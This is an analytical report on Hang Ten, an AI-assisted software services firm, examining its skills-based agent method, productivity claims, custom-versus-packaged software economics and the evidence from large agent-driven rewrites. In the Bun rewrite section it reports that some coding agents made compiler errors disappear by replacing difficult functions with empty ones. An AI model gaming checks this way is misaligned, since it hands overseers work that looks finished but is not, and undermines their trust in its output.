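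A second Aramco contract would be better evidence than the first, particularly if an operating department paid for it from its own budget after using the initial system for a year. So would a contract with another oil company that owns no shares in Hang Ten. Until then, Siemens Gamesa is the more useful reference for a prospective buyer because it has no known stake in the company. The same caution will apply to Xora if Hang Ten announces customers in Singapore. A contract with a company that Temasek partly owns would be real business, but Temasek's network might have helped a good deal in winning it.

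## How Hang Ten says it builds software

In the June press release on KBEW 98 Country, Hang Ten describes a method with three parts, which are agentic code generation, a library of reusable skills and an "expert FDE Bench" (FDE means forward-deployed engineer). Roughly, the engineer finds out what the customer needs, the AI agent writes the software, and the skills let it reuse what the company learned on earlier projects. Hang Ten's standard description of itself, further down the same release, has "deep domain expertise" in place of the engineers. The two are probably much the same, since most of a new company's expertise is what its employees know.

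Hang Ten seems to use "bench" to mean all its forward-deployed engineers, though in consulting the word usually means the people waiting for their next assignment. A company this small can't have many of these engineers. Enterprise DNA (2026) lists Tao Liu as senior vice president of forward deployed engineering, so the company has put one of its most senior people in charge of them.

### Hobie

Hang Ten also has an in-house framework called Hobie. Very little about it is public, and the June release doesn't mention it. Hobie is presumably one of the AI platforms on which the company plans to spend some of its September funding.

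It is not publicly known which AI models Hobie uses, how many skills the library holds, what tests the code has to pass, or whether a customer's data leaves the customer's own systems. Hang Ten has not published a comparison of the same job done with and without Hobie. API Evangelist's *Hang Ten* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of companies' technical interfaces, records a July scan of the company's public pages that found no interface descriptions and no agent skills. The entry scores Hang Ten at 7.2 out of 100. The low score doesn't count heavily against the company, because a services firm has little reason to publish its working tools, but outsiders have nothing to inspect.

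Hobie could be a substantial piece of engineering or a thin layer over a coding agent that anyone can buy. A customer might be happy with either, but an investor has more reason to care which it is, because a competitor could copy a thin layer in weeks.

### How a coding agent works

The steps below are typical of coding agents in general, and Hobie may differ from them.

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program called a harness. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The harness runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next command. The agent in Thoughtworks' *How agentic AI is reshaping software implementation* could read any file, run any command and inspect any log on the system where it worked. That access lets an agent find out when a program it wrote doesn't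 run.

A typical task goes like this:

1. An engineer writes a specification, which covers what the software must do, what it must leave alone and how to tell whether it works.
2. The agent reads the existing code, the structure of the database and some sample data.
3. It writes a plan, which the engineer can correct while mistakes are still cheap.
4. It creates or edits the files.
5. It runs the program and the tests.
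6. If a test fails, it reads the error message, changes the code and runs the tests again, as often as necessary.
7. An engineer reviews the result, then either sends it back or merges it into the version that the company uses.

The agent can do most of the middle steps alone. IBM's *What is agentic engineering?* says human engineers remain responsible for directing the work, the major technical decisions and the quality of the result. They need to remain responsible because the agent corrects only the mistakes its tests catch. For example, if no test covers the tax on exports to Norway, the software can pass every test and still get that tax wrong.

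### How an agent stores and loads a skill

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a public format for skills, Agent Skills, in October 2025. Hang Ten may use this format or one of its own. In Anthropic's format a skill is an ordinary folder. One for moving finance reports might look like this:

```
finance-report-migration/
    SKILL.md
    references/table-map.md
    scripts/compare_totals.py
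```

Only the file SKILL.md is required. It begins with the skill's name and a short description of when to use it, followed by instructions in plain language. In this example, one of the two optional files would list where the new system keeps each piece of data from the old one, and the other would be a small program that compares two sets of totals.

The agent starts by reading only the names and descriptions. If one matches the task, the agent reads the instructions, and it opens the extra files only when it needs them. Developers call this progressive disclosure. They use it because a model can handle only so much text at a time, and irrelevant text can make its output worse.

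Reading only the descriptions first saves the agent many tokens. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long, where a token is roughly four characters. Loading 300 such skills in full would take 360,000 tokens. If each description takes 100 tokens, the agent can scan all 300 descriptions in 30,000 tokens and then load the one skill it needs in another 1,200.

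A skill doesn't change the model, so Hang Ten could switch to a better model and keep its library. But a library like this is easy to copy because it is mostly short text files.

### The evidence on skills

Li and colleagues also tested whether skills help AI agents. They gave agents 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills, and used automated tests to mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. The skills had to offer general expertise for a type of task without giving the answer. They estimated that most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours and that 28 would take longer. They tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task under each condition, for 9,396 attempts in all.

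Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gains were below average in the two fields closest to Hang Ten's business. On 16 software engineering tasks the pass rate rose from 37.6% to 49.2%. On nine finance and economics tasks it rose from 19.1% to 33.3%, so agents with a suitable skill still failed two thirds of the time. The gains are more useful than the pass rates themselves, which are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail today because they include some weak models and stronger ones have come out since.

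It is good evidence that a skills library can help. Mayfield's claim that Hang Ten's leverage "grows with every project" also requires the library to keep improving as it grows, and some of the other results suggest that this is hard. Compact and standard-length skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points, but the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, against 18 or 19 for those with fewer. Differences between the tasks may explain part of these gaps, since the long and short skills were used on different tasks. Still, a firm that adds a page of lessons after every project and never deletes any could end up with a worse library.

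Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because the skill contained one correct but cumbersome procedure and no guidance on when to do something simpler.

In the three combinations where Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills, pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. The agents had to write the skills before attempting the task, so an agent that summarised a finished project might do better. For now, it seems safer to have someone who knows the subject write and prune each skill. At Hang Ten, that person is probably a forward-deployed engineer who also has customers to serve.

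The harness also affected the results, which matters for Hobie. With skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of the tasks in Google's harness and 52.8% in OpenHands, an open-source one, while GPT-5.5 did about equally well in OpenHands and in OpenAI's harness. A good in-house framework could therefore add several percentage points to the pass rate with one model and almost nothing with another.

In all these tests the agent had only a handful of relevant skills to look through. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a newer benchmark from Oxford, criticizes most of the evidence on skills for this, because in real use an agent has to choose from whatever library it has, often with notes from earlier work in its memory. The benchmark will compare hand-picked skills with automatic choice from a library, but only its design has been published so far, and its tasks are in biology and materials science.

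### Moving Halden's finance reports

Suppose that the old accounting system at Halden Pumps' Polish factory is itself an SAP product, from the generation before the one Halden is installing. Over fifteen years, programmers have written 120 custom reports for it in ABAP, SAP's programming language. Halden wants the useful ones in the new system. (The numbers are invented, but the technical problems are common ones.)

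The forward-deployed engineer starts with the usage log, which shows that nobody has run 70 of the reports in the past year. Before dropping them, she asks the accounts department and learns that two are for tax inspections, which happen every few years. SAP's standard reports now cover 25 of the other 50, so she needs to move the remaining 25 and the two tax reports, 27 in all.

One of these reports shows the profit on each distributor after rebates. The engineer sits with the accountant who uses it and learns that he subtracts one distributor by hand every month, because Halden bought that company in 2019, making sales to it internal, and nobody changed the report. AI Engineer (2026), in notes on a conference talk about this kind of work, describes such exceptions and informal decisions as employee knowledge that is difficult to extract. The engineer adds the exclusion to the specification,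 along with a test that the new report matches the accountant's corrected version of the old one for each of the past twelve months.

The agent now finds the skill for moving finance reports and reads its instructions. The old system keeps ledger and cost-accounting entries in separate tables, while the new one combines them in a single large table, the Universal Journal. The skill's table map covers this change. The agent reads the old ABAP program, plans the new one, and writes it after the engineer approves the plan. Then it runs the comparison.

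Ten months match, but November is €4,180 too high. The agent traces the difference to a step that removes duplicate lines only when they are next to each other. Nobody had noticed because the old database happened to return the lines in order, but the new one is not guaranteed to. The agent adds an instruction to sort the lines first, and November matches.

The two reports differ by €950 for March, and here the new one is right, because someone typed a wrong exchange rate into the old program years ago. An agent told to match the old figures might well copy the mistake, and the test would then pass. The engineer has to notice the error, and somebody at Halden has to decide whether to correct a figure that managers have already seen. After that, the accountant uses the new report alongside the old one for a month, then signs it off.

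The agent did nearly all the programming in this example. The engineer dealt with the tax inspections, the internal sales and the exchange rate, none of which was a programming problem. Hang Ten has to hire people who can do that and also supervise an agent, and they are in demand. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Google has sharply increased its recruitment of forward-deployed engineers and made its interviews for the job much simpler.

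Suppose a dairy company asks Hang Ten to move its reports between the same two SAP products. The table map still applies, since SAP designed both sets of tables, and so does the program that compares totals. The engineer can add a line to the skill about sorting before removing duplicates, so the agent will check for that fault at the start. She can also add a reminder to ask about tax inspections, which may save more trouble than the code does.

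The dairy can't reuse Halden's account codes, twelve months of correct totals or decision about the exchange rate. It has its own oddities, such as paying farmers according to the fat content of their milk, and another engineer has to sit with another accountant to find them. Halden's rebate terms are confidential and must stay out of the library. Halden may also own the code Hang Ten wrote for it, depending on the contract, and Hang Ten hasn't published its contract terms. A third customer moving to Oracle's finance software could reuse even less, because the table map would be useless.

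Even the shared parts need maintenance. Nous Research's *Bundled Skills Catalog* describes one way to maintain the library that comes with the Hermes agent. Each user gets a copy of the skills, and later updates skip any that the user has edited. If Hang Ten worked like this and changed a skill to suit the dairy, the dairy's copy would miss later corrections until someone merged them by hand. Companies that customise SAP's software have much the same problem with SAP's updates.

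### The case for bespoke software

Moving reports into a new SAP system is still work on an off-the-shelf product. Hang Ten argues more broadly that companies should need much less of that product.

Thousands of companies share the cost of writing a standard finance system, and each then pays to adapt it. When code was expensive, the savings from sharing outweighed the bad fit. Everest Group, a research firm, says big companies preferred to buy because building software took a long time, needed large engineering teams and led to high maintenance costs. If agents make code cheap enough, writing exactly what a company needs becomes cheaper than buying, because sharing saves less while the bad fit costs as much as ever. Chaddha makes a stronger claim, that agentic code generation "collapses" the cost of bespoke software.

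Sources with no stake in Hang Ten offer some support for this. Forrester's *AppGen Is An Existential Threat To The Enterprise App Business* predicts that companies will replace many of their applications with AI-generated ones, partly because models have already learned how ordinary business applications work. Forrester interviewed a man who had generated a program for managing sea containers and was amazed by the platform's knowledge of his industry. Deloitte's *The changing economics of enterprise software* argues that AI removes constraints that used to make bespoke systems risky, provided that the underlying engineering is sound, though Deloitte sells advice on such projects. More than a third of companies say they have replaced at least one subscription product with something custom-built, according to Business Data Solutions' *Nishar & Nohria — The End of One-Size-Fits-All Enterprise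 Software* (2026), a summary of an article by those two writers. Replacing a single product is enough for a company to be counted, and the replacements could be mostly small tools.

The weak point in the argument is that agents also make it cheaper to adapt a standard product, as they did with Halden's reports. Building is also only part of the cost. Over a number of years,

total cost = cost to build or adapt + years × yearly cost of licences and upkeep.

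The table applies this to Halden over ten years. It uses the integrator's $8.6 million bill from the earlier example, and the other figures are guesses.

| Option | Build or adapt | Each year | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt SAP, without AI | $8.6m | $1.1m | $19.6m |
| Bespoke, without AI | $30m | $3m | $60m |
| Bespoke, AI cuts building cost by 80% | $6m | $3m | $36m |
| Bespoke, AI also cuts upkeep by two thirds | $6m | $1m | $16m |
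| Adapt SAP, AI halves the cost of adapting | $4.3m | $1.1m | $15.3m |

With these numbers, cutting the cost of building by 80% does not by itself make bespoke software the better choice. The cost of upkeep also has to fall a lot, and even then the result is close once SAP's customers use AI too. Different guesses would change the order of the last two rows. But the finance system will probably run for ten years or more, so a buyer should ask Hang Ten at least as much about upkeep as about the speed of the first version.

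### What a packaged product also supplies

A good part of what SAP's customers pay for each year is work they never see. Suppose Poland changes the format of the invoices that companies must send to the tax office. SAP's staff read the new rules, write the change once and spread the cost across all the customers that do business there. With a bespoke system, Halden or Hang Ten has to notice the change, interpret it and update the program before the deadline. An agent might write the code in an hour, but somebody still has to be responsible for reading the rules correctly.

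Forrester's *When Code Is Free, What's Left To Sell?* argues that a subscription is hard to justify if someone who understands the problem can reproduce 80% of its value in a weekend. It considers Workday's human-resources software easier to justify, because its compliance rules satisfy auditors in 30 jurisdictions. A custom system for Halden would need to cover only the three countries where it operates, but their rules would still have to be correct and up to date.

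The comparison is less clear-cut for security fixes. SAP has a security team, outside researchers search its products for flaws, and one fix protects every customer that installs it. But an attacker who finds a flaw first can use it against thousands of companies. A custom program is a less tempting target, but fewer people look for its flaws, and it almost certainly contains open-source components that need regular patches.

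Auditors want to know who changed an entry, when, and with whose approval. An agent can easily add a log of this to a bespoke system, but the auditors would still be new to the system. They have examined hundreds of SAP installations and know where the controls are and how they fail. They have to learn a program that only Halden uses from scratch, and they will bill Halden for the extra work. SAP is also extending these functions to AI. In October 2026 it announced a gateway that monitors and audits companies' use of AI, and an assistant to help them comply with the European Union's AI Act.

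Halden would also need someone to fix the software in year six. *Everyone's a software engineer now* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how engineering teams inherit the tools that colleagues made with AI when those tools break. Hang Ten's approach is better because experienced engineers supervise the work and the company offers to run the software afterwards. But Halden would then depend on one small supplier for a program that nobody else knows. It should at least insist on owning the code, the tests and the specification, so that another firm with another agent could take over.

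Companies also have reasons to buy software that remain even when code is cheap to produce. Evans points out in *AI, tools and transformation* that a small firm can manage its few graduate recruits with email and a shared spreadsheet, while PwC, which hires 3,000 to 4,000 a year, uses dedicated software. PwC could presumably have managed with general tools, but the dedicated product gives it a fixed way of doing the job that thousands of people can follow.

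SAP naturally expects customers to keep buying software. Its chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, told ITWeb in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* that customers see no need to build and own an AI agent where SAP supplies one for its core areas. The investment firm Generation held more than 50 calls with chief information officers for *Our thinking on enterprise software in a world of AI* and came to believe that many software companies are well positioned, although it has long invested in such companies.

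The argument for bespoke software therefore looks stronger for a company's peripheral systems than for its core ones. Halden could keep SAP for its ledger, payroll and tax, and have Hang Ten build the rebate calculation and the distributor reports around it. Halden differs from other manufacturers in those two areas, and no vendor is tracking the law for it there. Hang Ten's SAP migrations and managed service fit this division better than its launch argument does.

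Hang Ten could move further towards the centre by maintaining some of the software for several customers at once. Everest Group sees demand for something similar, ready-made modules that a company can easily change, which it calls "Custom Off-the-Shelf". If Hang Ten kept a Polish invoicing module up to date for ten customers, they would share the cost of following the law, and Hang Ten would achieve the kind of reuse Mayfield is hoping for. The module would also be an off-the-shelf product, and Hang Ten would need permanent staff to maintain it.

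## Whether three people can do the work of thirty

Hang Ten says some of its projects take two to four people where the same work might once have taken about 30. It also claims a tenfold improvement in cost, speed or both, and says it can build software at "close to zero marginal cost". The company has not published any project's tasks, hours or finished results, which an outsider would need to check these claims.

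The wording is vague, and "some" could mean two projects. The team of 30 is an estimate of what another supplier would have sent, and Hang Ten has an obvious reason to guess high. A company with 20 to 25 employees also couldn't put 30 people on a project, so it will tend to choose work that a few people can manage. An outsider can't conclude much from its small teams until one of them finishes a job for which an integrator had quoted a large team.

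Sikka's statements vary in strength. In June he wrote only that AI had "materially cut" the marginal cost of building software, according to Channel Dive. In that month's press release, which SVDaily carried, he said a few companies were already "building in days what used to take years". A company that did two years' work in a week would be about a hundred times as fast, so "tenfold" is one of the milder versions of the claim.

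Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. For copies of a finished program, it has been close to zero for decades, which is why selling standard software is so profitable. A new program for one customer still costs money, because somebody has to find out what that customer needs. The phrase is defensible if it refers only to the code.

### Fewer people, less time or a lower bill

"Cost, speed or both" can describe very different projects. Halden's invented project would take 30 people 18 months, or 540 person-months. The table shows some ways to improve on that.

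| Team | Duration | Person-months | Gain in labour | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people | 18 months | 540 | none | none |
| 3 people | 18 months | 54 | 10 times | none |
| 30 people | 1.8 months | 54 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 3 people | 1.8 months | 5.4 | 100 times | 10 times |

If three people take the same 18 months as thirty, they save nine tenths of the labour, but Halden waits as long for its system. If they finish in under two months, they use about a hundredth of the labour, which would be an extraordinary result. Hang Ten's claim covers team size but not duration, so it fits either case.

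Hang Ten may keep part of any saving rather than pass it all on in its price. Halden also pays for the time of its own accountants and purchasing staff, who spend months answering questions, cleaning up supplier records and testing. If they put in 120 person-months at $10,000 each, that adds $1.2 million to the integrator's bill of $8.64 million, for a total of $9.84 million.

If the supplier's bill falls tenfold, to $864,000, and Halden's staff do as much work as before, the total cost falls by a factor of 4.8, to about $2.06 million, which is still excellent. But a team of three may hand some work back to the customer, such as testing that the integrator's juniors used to do. If Halden's own labour rises by half, the total cost falls by a factor of only 3.7. A customer who wants to know how much Hang Ten has saved it should log its own staff's hours from the start.

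### The work that agents don't speed up

When a tool speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the overall gain:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original work that the tool accelerates, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. It applies equally well to person-months.

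If coding is 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the remaining work is 60% + 4%, or 64% of the original, and the overall gain is 1.56 times. If coding took no work at all, the other 60% would remain, so the gain would be 1.67 times and a team of 30 would shrink to 18.

A tenfold gain leaves only a tenth of the work, so AI has to affect at least 90% of the project, and at exactly 90% it has to eliminate all of that work. If AI instead makes the work it affects 20 times faster, which is more realistic, it has to affect almost 95% of the project. Hang Ten's claim is therefore largely about work other than programming.

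The next table splits Halden's project into kinds of work. The shares and speed-ups are guesses, chosen to show what a tenfold gain would require.

| Kind of work | Share of the project | Cautious speed-up | Ambitious speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out and agreeing what the system should do | 20% | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| Configuration and code | 40% | 10 times | 50 times |
| Moving the data | 15% | 3 times | 10 times |
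| Testing | 15% | 3 times | 10 times |
| Training and project management | 10% | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| Whole project | 100% | 2.9 times | 9.3 times |

Ten people could do the work of 30 under the cautious guesses, and about three could under the ambitious ones, so the claim isn't absurd. But it depends less on coding than one might expect. If coding becomes ten times faster instead of 50 and the other guesses stay ambitious, the overall gain is still 7.1 times. If finding out and agreeing what the system should do speeds up only 1.5 times, the gain drops to 5.2 times.

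The formula leaves out that a small team needs less coordination. Thirty people form 435 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while three people form only three. Much of a large team's project management exists because the team is large, so shrinking the team also reduces the work, which can let the team shrink further. Hang Ten's experienced engineers may also quickly make decisions that a junior consultant would take to a meeting.

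Elapsed time is harder to cut than labour, because some steps have fixed lengths. A tenfold gain in speed would leave Halden about 55 days for the whole project. Closing one month's books in both the old and new systems takes a month, however many agents are available, which is more than half of that time.

### Understanding the old system

Agents have begun to help with work other than coding. They can draft specifications, propose how old fields map to new ones, write tests and summarise interviews. They probably help most by reading old programs that nobody understands any more.

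Thoughtworks' *Accelerating mainframe modernization with genAI* describes a car manufacturer that wanted to replace a sales system containing about 15 million lines of COBOL, an old programming language. Two people working full-time needed six weeks, plus a review by one of the manufacturer's experts, to work out what 10,000 lines did. At that rate, understanding the whole system would take about 350 person-years before anyone designed its replacement.

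The manufacturer tried generative AI, but its experts found the output only 60% accurate. Thoughtworks then used its own tool, which combines a language model with a map of how the parts of the program connect. Thoughtworks, which sells the tool, says it made the work dramatically faster. The plan was to leave the mainframe by the end of 2025, so the 60% figure comes from much weaker models than today's, and a current agent would almost certainly do better.

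The main bottleneck, however, was the manufacturer's own experts, who were spread across too many teams. A better explanation of the old code saves them from having to correct bad reports. Thoughtworks wanted them to spend that time designing the new system, which still required their help. Hang Ten will have the same problem if the one accountant who understands Halden's rebates is available only on Thursday afternoons.

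Some of what matters isn't in the code, like the distributor that Halden's accountant subtracts by hand. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, warns that an unsupervised agent in an old system may produce something that appears to work but has the wrong design and brittle tests. This is partly why the cautious column shows such a small gain for finding out what to build.

### Two very large rewrites

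The best public evidence that small teams can do the work of large ones comes from programmers who used agents to port large programs. Porting means translating a program into another programming language without changing its behaviour.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and its team kept having to fix memory errors that Rust largely prevents. Sumner supervised the agents alone and merged the finished port after 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

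He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and had it write the results into a guide for the other agents. He then tried the process on three files before translating all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others checked it for faults, and another made the corrections.

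The first full version didn't run, and once Sumner had reorganised its parts it produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which stop a program from being built. Some agents removed errors by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, so he changed their instructions. He then had the agents work through Bun's existing tests. Two days after the first run on the automated test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Eventually all the tests passed on six platforms, with more than a million checks on one platform alone. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

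The size of the gain depends a great deal on what one measures:

- Labour fell from 36 person-months to 11 days, a gain of about 100 times.
- Elapsed time fell from a year to 11 days, about 33 times.
- The AI bill would have been around $165,000 at public prices. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, as assumed earlier, the port cost about $177,000 in all, against $1.2 million for three engineers. That is a gain of about seven times.

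So cutting labour a hundredfold can still cut cost less than tenfold. The AI use cost about 31 cents for each line of the original code. These figures also cover only the work up to the merge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began using the new version about five weeks later, and the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its models before release, so both he and his employer benefit from a favourable account. But the code is public, and anyone can run the tests.

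GitHub, which hosts code for software developers, rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. Toub (2026), who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub added the code in 128 separate changes while it kept releasing new versions of the product.

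GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls that true "in a narrow sense", because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the new program to other software. Nobody has published their hours, so the labour saved can't be calculated. The AI bill was about $120,000.

Toub has estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, it was finished 3.6 to 7.2 times faster, a much smaller gain than Bun's. This is probably partly because GitHub replaced the program gradually while other people were still changing it. A company that can't stop its accounts department for 11 days would have to do the same.

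### Why a port is easier than a finance system

Software developers long regarded rewrites as a classic mistake. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites the programmer Joel Spolsky, who wrote in 2000 that the browser company Netscape had made the worst possible strategic error by rewriting its code from scratch. The article also lists companies that have recently rewritten or begun to rewrite large programs, including Shopify, X and Discord. Several of these projects are unfinished, and companies seldom announce that they have abandoned a rewrite, so the list may make rewrites look more successful than they are.

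In late 2025, Microsoft advertised a job with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* admires the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. The Bun port has since run at a rate of nearly 1.5 million lines a month. The warning now looks too pessimistic for a well-tested program, but it still has some merit for board members in finance and government with old systems to replace, who were part of its intended audience.

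A port starts with an exact description of the result, because the old program already does everything the new one should. When the agents were unsure what a function should do, they could look at the original. Bun's tests were also written in a different language from Bun itself, so the agents could run them on the new version without translating them.

Nobody has a complete set of correct results to test Halden's new finance system against. Halden wants it to behave differently from the three old systems, which disagree with each other and are sometimes wrong, as with the mistyped exchange rate.

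Sumner also wrote the first version of Bun. He knew what the program should do, noticed when the agents went wrong and could approve the result himself. A Hang Ten engineer arrives at Halden knowing SAP's products but not Halden, and has to get decisions from people in three countries who have other jobs. The Bun project also didn't require cleaning up supplier records or teaching accountants a new way of working.

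Some business software projects are much closer to a port. When agents move 2,000 custom reports from one SAP system to another, they have old programs to read and old results to match, and a mistake in one report usually doesn't affect the others. A few people might well do the work of 30 on a project like that. Replacing the finance system itself involves far more decisions, and the rewrites are weak evidence of how quickly a company can make them.

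### Experiments on developers and freelance work

Estimates of the time saved on the rewrites depend on the engineer's guess at how long the work would otherwise have taken. A randomised trial gives a better comparison, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published one in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, then compared how long the tasks took.

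The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. That result is dated, because they mostly used models from early 2025 that could do far less on their own than current agents. But their misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. If experienced people can be that wrong about their own work, Hang Ten's estimate that three people can do the work of thirty deserves some caution, even if the company is sincere.

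METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the original trial now needed about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both results were still consistent with AI having no effect. METR thought the new figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers had stopped submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those may well have been the tasks on which AI helped most.

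This problem will make good trials harder to run as the tools improve. It also means the most careful measurements are out of date, while the newest evidence consists mainly of success stories. The average gain for developers is probably much larger now than METR's figures, but no trial has shown that it is close to tenfold.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is more recent and tests agents working without a human colleague. It contains 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, that took professionals almost 29 hours each on average. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

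At the start, in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The best score may be much higher in another year, but for now the best agent still fails on more than half of the projects.

A rough calculation shows how much that matters to a team that relies on agents. Assume that an agent attempts every task in a project, that a person spends a tenth of the original effort checking each result, and that somebody redoes every failure from scratch. Then

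work remaining = share of tasks the agent fails + share of effort spent on checking.

If the agent succeeds 41.3% of the time, the team still has to do the other 58.7% of the work and spend another 10% of the original effort on checking. That makes the team about 1.5 times as productive as before. A tenfold gain with that much checking would require an agent that never fails. If checking took only 5% of the original effort, the agent would have to succeed 95% of the time.

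Real teams should do better than this, because an engineer can often repair a failed attempt and won't give the agent tasks it is bad at. The index also contains much visual work that has little to do with finance systems. But its projects come with a complete brief and don't require discussions with the client, and those discussions are a large part of the job of Hang Ten's engineers.

### Why few companies see the gain in their profits

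McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. That finding and the half a million lines of code in 11 days can both be true, though they seem hard to reconcile.

Part of the explanation is that most companies spend little on making software. Suppose Halden has annual sales of $400 million and an operating profit of $40 million, and spends $4 million a year on custom software work. If it used agents for all of that work, the 2.9-fold gain in the cautious column above would save about $2.6 million, or 6.6% of its profit. If it used them for a tenth of the work, the saving would be about 0.7% of profit, which is less than the difference between a good and a bad month of pump sales.

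The time saved may not increase Halden's profit. A programmer who finishes a report in an hour usually starts on the next one, and Halden still pays the same salary. That profit rises only if the company hires fewer people, pays its suppliers less or gets something valuable from the extra reports. It also has to pay for the AI tools and for staff to learn to use them.

A survey like this has limits too, because it relies on managers' impressions, and they may have no reliable way to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in a year. "Any effect" also counts tiny and large savings the same. The answers cover every use of AI, including chatbots for drafting emails, so they are a poor guide to how much a company gains when skilled engineers and agents rebuild a whole system. If Hang Ten's method is as good as the company says, its customers could be exceptions, but they would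 still have to turn the saved labour into lower spending or better operations.

The rewrites point to another reason. Sumner writes that without AI his team would have kept fixing Bun's faults one by one instead of porting it. Toub likewise says that GitHub could not have afforded its rewrite without AI. Neither project saved a year of salaries, because neither employer would otherwise have paid them. Each employer spent more than $100,000 on AI and got a better program, which may be worth a great deal but won't appear as a cut in costs.

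Many of Hang Ten's projects could be like this. If Halden has put up with a slow month-end process for ten years because fixing it would have taken 30 people, a team of three can make the fix worthwhile. Halden would be right to go ahead if the improvement is worth more than the bill. But its spending on software would go up, and it wouldn't save the cost of the other 27 people because it was never going to hire them.

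## Who checks the software

Hang Ten's customers or independent third parties do the final quality checks and certification (formal sign-off by an accountable party), whatever testing Hang Ten's engineers and agents do first. At Halden Pumps, the finance director would sign off the new ledger, and outside auditors would examine it before giving an opinion on the accounts.

S. Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of Infosys, thinks this checking is becoming the programmer's main job. In Mint's *Engineers must be retrained to review, certify AI-written code, not write it* (2026), he warns that AI can hallucinate or leave bugs or back doors in code. He adds that reviewing code takes a superior understanding of programming, which may make good reviewers hard to find.

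In July 2025, while at Vianai, Sikka and his son Varin, of Stanford, published *Hallucination Stations*, a short paper on the limits of language models. They argue that beyond a certain complexity a model can neither carry out a task correctly nor check whether another model has. If they are right, the final check on an agent's software has to come from something other than another agent.

They thank Navin Budhiraja and Sanjay Rajagopalan, who were both then at Vianai, for advice and criticism. Both are now leaders at Hang Ten, so Sikka brought some people with him from Vianai.

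### The argument for a hard limit

A language model turns each token of text into a list of d numbers. In a large model, d is typically several thousand. The Sikkas' argument has four steps:

1. The amount of computation depends on the length of the prompt and not on how hard the question is. The model compares every token with every other, so a prompt of N tokens costs roughly N²·d operations.
2. Some tasks take more steps than that. Here the Sikkas rely on the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, a computer with enough extra time can always solve some problems that it couldn't solve before.
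3. Theorem 1 combines these two points. If a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". For an O(n³) task, doubling n multiplies the work by about eight.
4. Checking an answer can take as much work as finding it, or more, so a second agent with the same limit can't reliably check the first.

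They illustrate the last step with the travelling-salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits n cities and returns to the start. Confirming that a proposed route is the shortest, without using any shortcuts, requires comparing it with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes. For 20 cities that is about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, far more than N²·d for an ordinary prompt.

They also counted the operations in the first step. A small Llama model ran exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed a small equation.

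The Sikkas' definition of hallucination includes correct answers that the model reached without carrying out the computation properly, but a customer would mostly care whether the answer was correct.

### Where the proof fails

The computation in the first step is for one pass through the model, which produces one token. The model then adds that token to the text and makes another pass, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes. A user called hwayne makes this objection in yonkeltron's thread *Hallucination Stations* on the discussion site Lobsters, pointing out that a processor also does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle but can still sort a list.

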